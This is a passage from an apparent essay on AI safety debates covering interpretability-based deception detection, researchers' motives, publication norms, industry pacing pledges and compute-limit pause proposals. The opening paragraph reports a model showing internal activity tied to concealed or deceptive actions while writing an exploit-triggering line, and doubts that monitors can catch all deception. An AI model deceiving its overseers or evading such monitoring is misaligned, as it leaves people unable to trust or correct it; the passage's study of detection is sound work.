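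Much therefore depends on whether people can catch a model deceiving them. One commenter noted that Anthropic had used interpretability to examine its models since Claude Sonnet 4.5. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, its researchers had seen activity linked to concealed or deceptive actions as the model wrote the line that set off an exploit. Someone else offered to bet $90 against $10 that people would eventually agree that no method of this period had come close to tracking deception reliably. This person was impressed by the tools but thought they mostly find deception that a model represents explicitly, and could miss a model that deceives itself. Catching some deception is enough to improve the next model, but the plan depends on catching something closer to all of it.

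### Engineers in an arms race

Ngo and Marks ended by arguing over which comparison fits alignment researchers. Ngo compared the present to the years before the First World War, when each government had fairly sensible reasons to arm and the result was a disaster. Marks thought this applied best to people trying to make their favourite company win. He saw himself as more like a medic, or an engineer who makes weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this will also help his army fight. Ngo liked this second comparison, and imagined a peace movement whose leaders made weapons so precise that governments poured money into them, until improving weapons became the usual career for people who wanted peace. Such a movement, he wrote, could no longer tell its sincere members from the others.

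Marks proposed testing his own motives by asking whether he would be glad for every AI developer to have his results. If he would, he probably isn't working mainly to put Anthropic ahead. This nearly reverses the older rule, under which people proved their good intentions by keeping results private. Marks admitted that he now publishes less than he used to. Some of his work is too mundane to write up, and some involves confidential details of how Anthropic trains its models. Some would improve other companies' products, so he would have to argue for publication with colleagues who care more about winning the commercial race or worry about speeding up competitors. Ngo expected weapons engineers to have the same trouble.

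Jan Kulveit, who leads the Prague group ACS, doubted that individual virtue could solve the problem. He argued that when people repeatedly have to give up money and status, most of them come to believe that the rewarding choice is harmless or even helpful, rather than knowingly choosing to do harm. Clever people, he added, just find cleverer justifications. Kulveit guessed that changing the incentives would be better than relying on sacrifice. Ngo answered that he was addressing the few people who could resist such pressure, and that small groups had shaped the field before.

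### From abstaining to slowing down together

Changing the incentives means changing what companies and governments do. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in 2025, uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to hold back or steer AI development when safety requires it. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. In September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

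This differs from the older norm, which applied even to people acting alone. Soares thought that each researcher who refrained from advancing AI helped a little, whatever the others did. A frontier company that wants a coordinated slowdown can consistently keep training stronger models, which the older norm forbids, until its competitors agree to slow down too, arguing that stopping alone would only give them the lead. Evaluators may discover a danger, but their presence doesn't slow anything down.

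Ngo quotes Carl Shulman, a long-standing researcher on AI risk, who argued that a pause would have much more effect at a later stage, and that a voluntary pause now might use up the willingness to pause when it matters more. Ngo is sceptical of this, as he is of most arguments about timing. Shulman's argument is strongest if willingness to pause is limited and each pause uses some of it up. It is weaker if people become more willing to pause after seeing others do it, because an early pause could then make later ones easier.

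A volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI said its central demand was international agreements that restrict computing power throughout the supply chain, with ways to verify and enforce them. Ngo admires the campaigners' courage but worries about what politicians would do with the idea. He can easily imagine a law with "pause" in its name that in practice lets only the president's favourite company continue, or moves all AI development into the military. A researcher who declines a job doesn't create this risk, because she gains no power over anyone else.

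Limits on computing power have a large advantage over the older norm because an inspector can count chips without deciding whether the people using them are doing alignment or capabilities research. But automated alignment research also needs chips, and AI companies will want an exemption for it. Marks likes the idea of requiring these companies to spend a substantial share of their computing power on research that they make public, partly as a way to coordinate a slowdown. It is easier to verify that research is public than to verify a researcher's purpose, but public research isn't necessarily about safety, and if a rule required safety research, someone would have to define the term.
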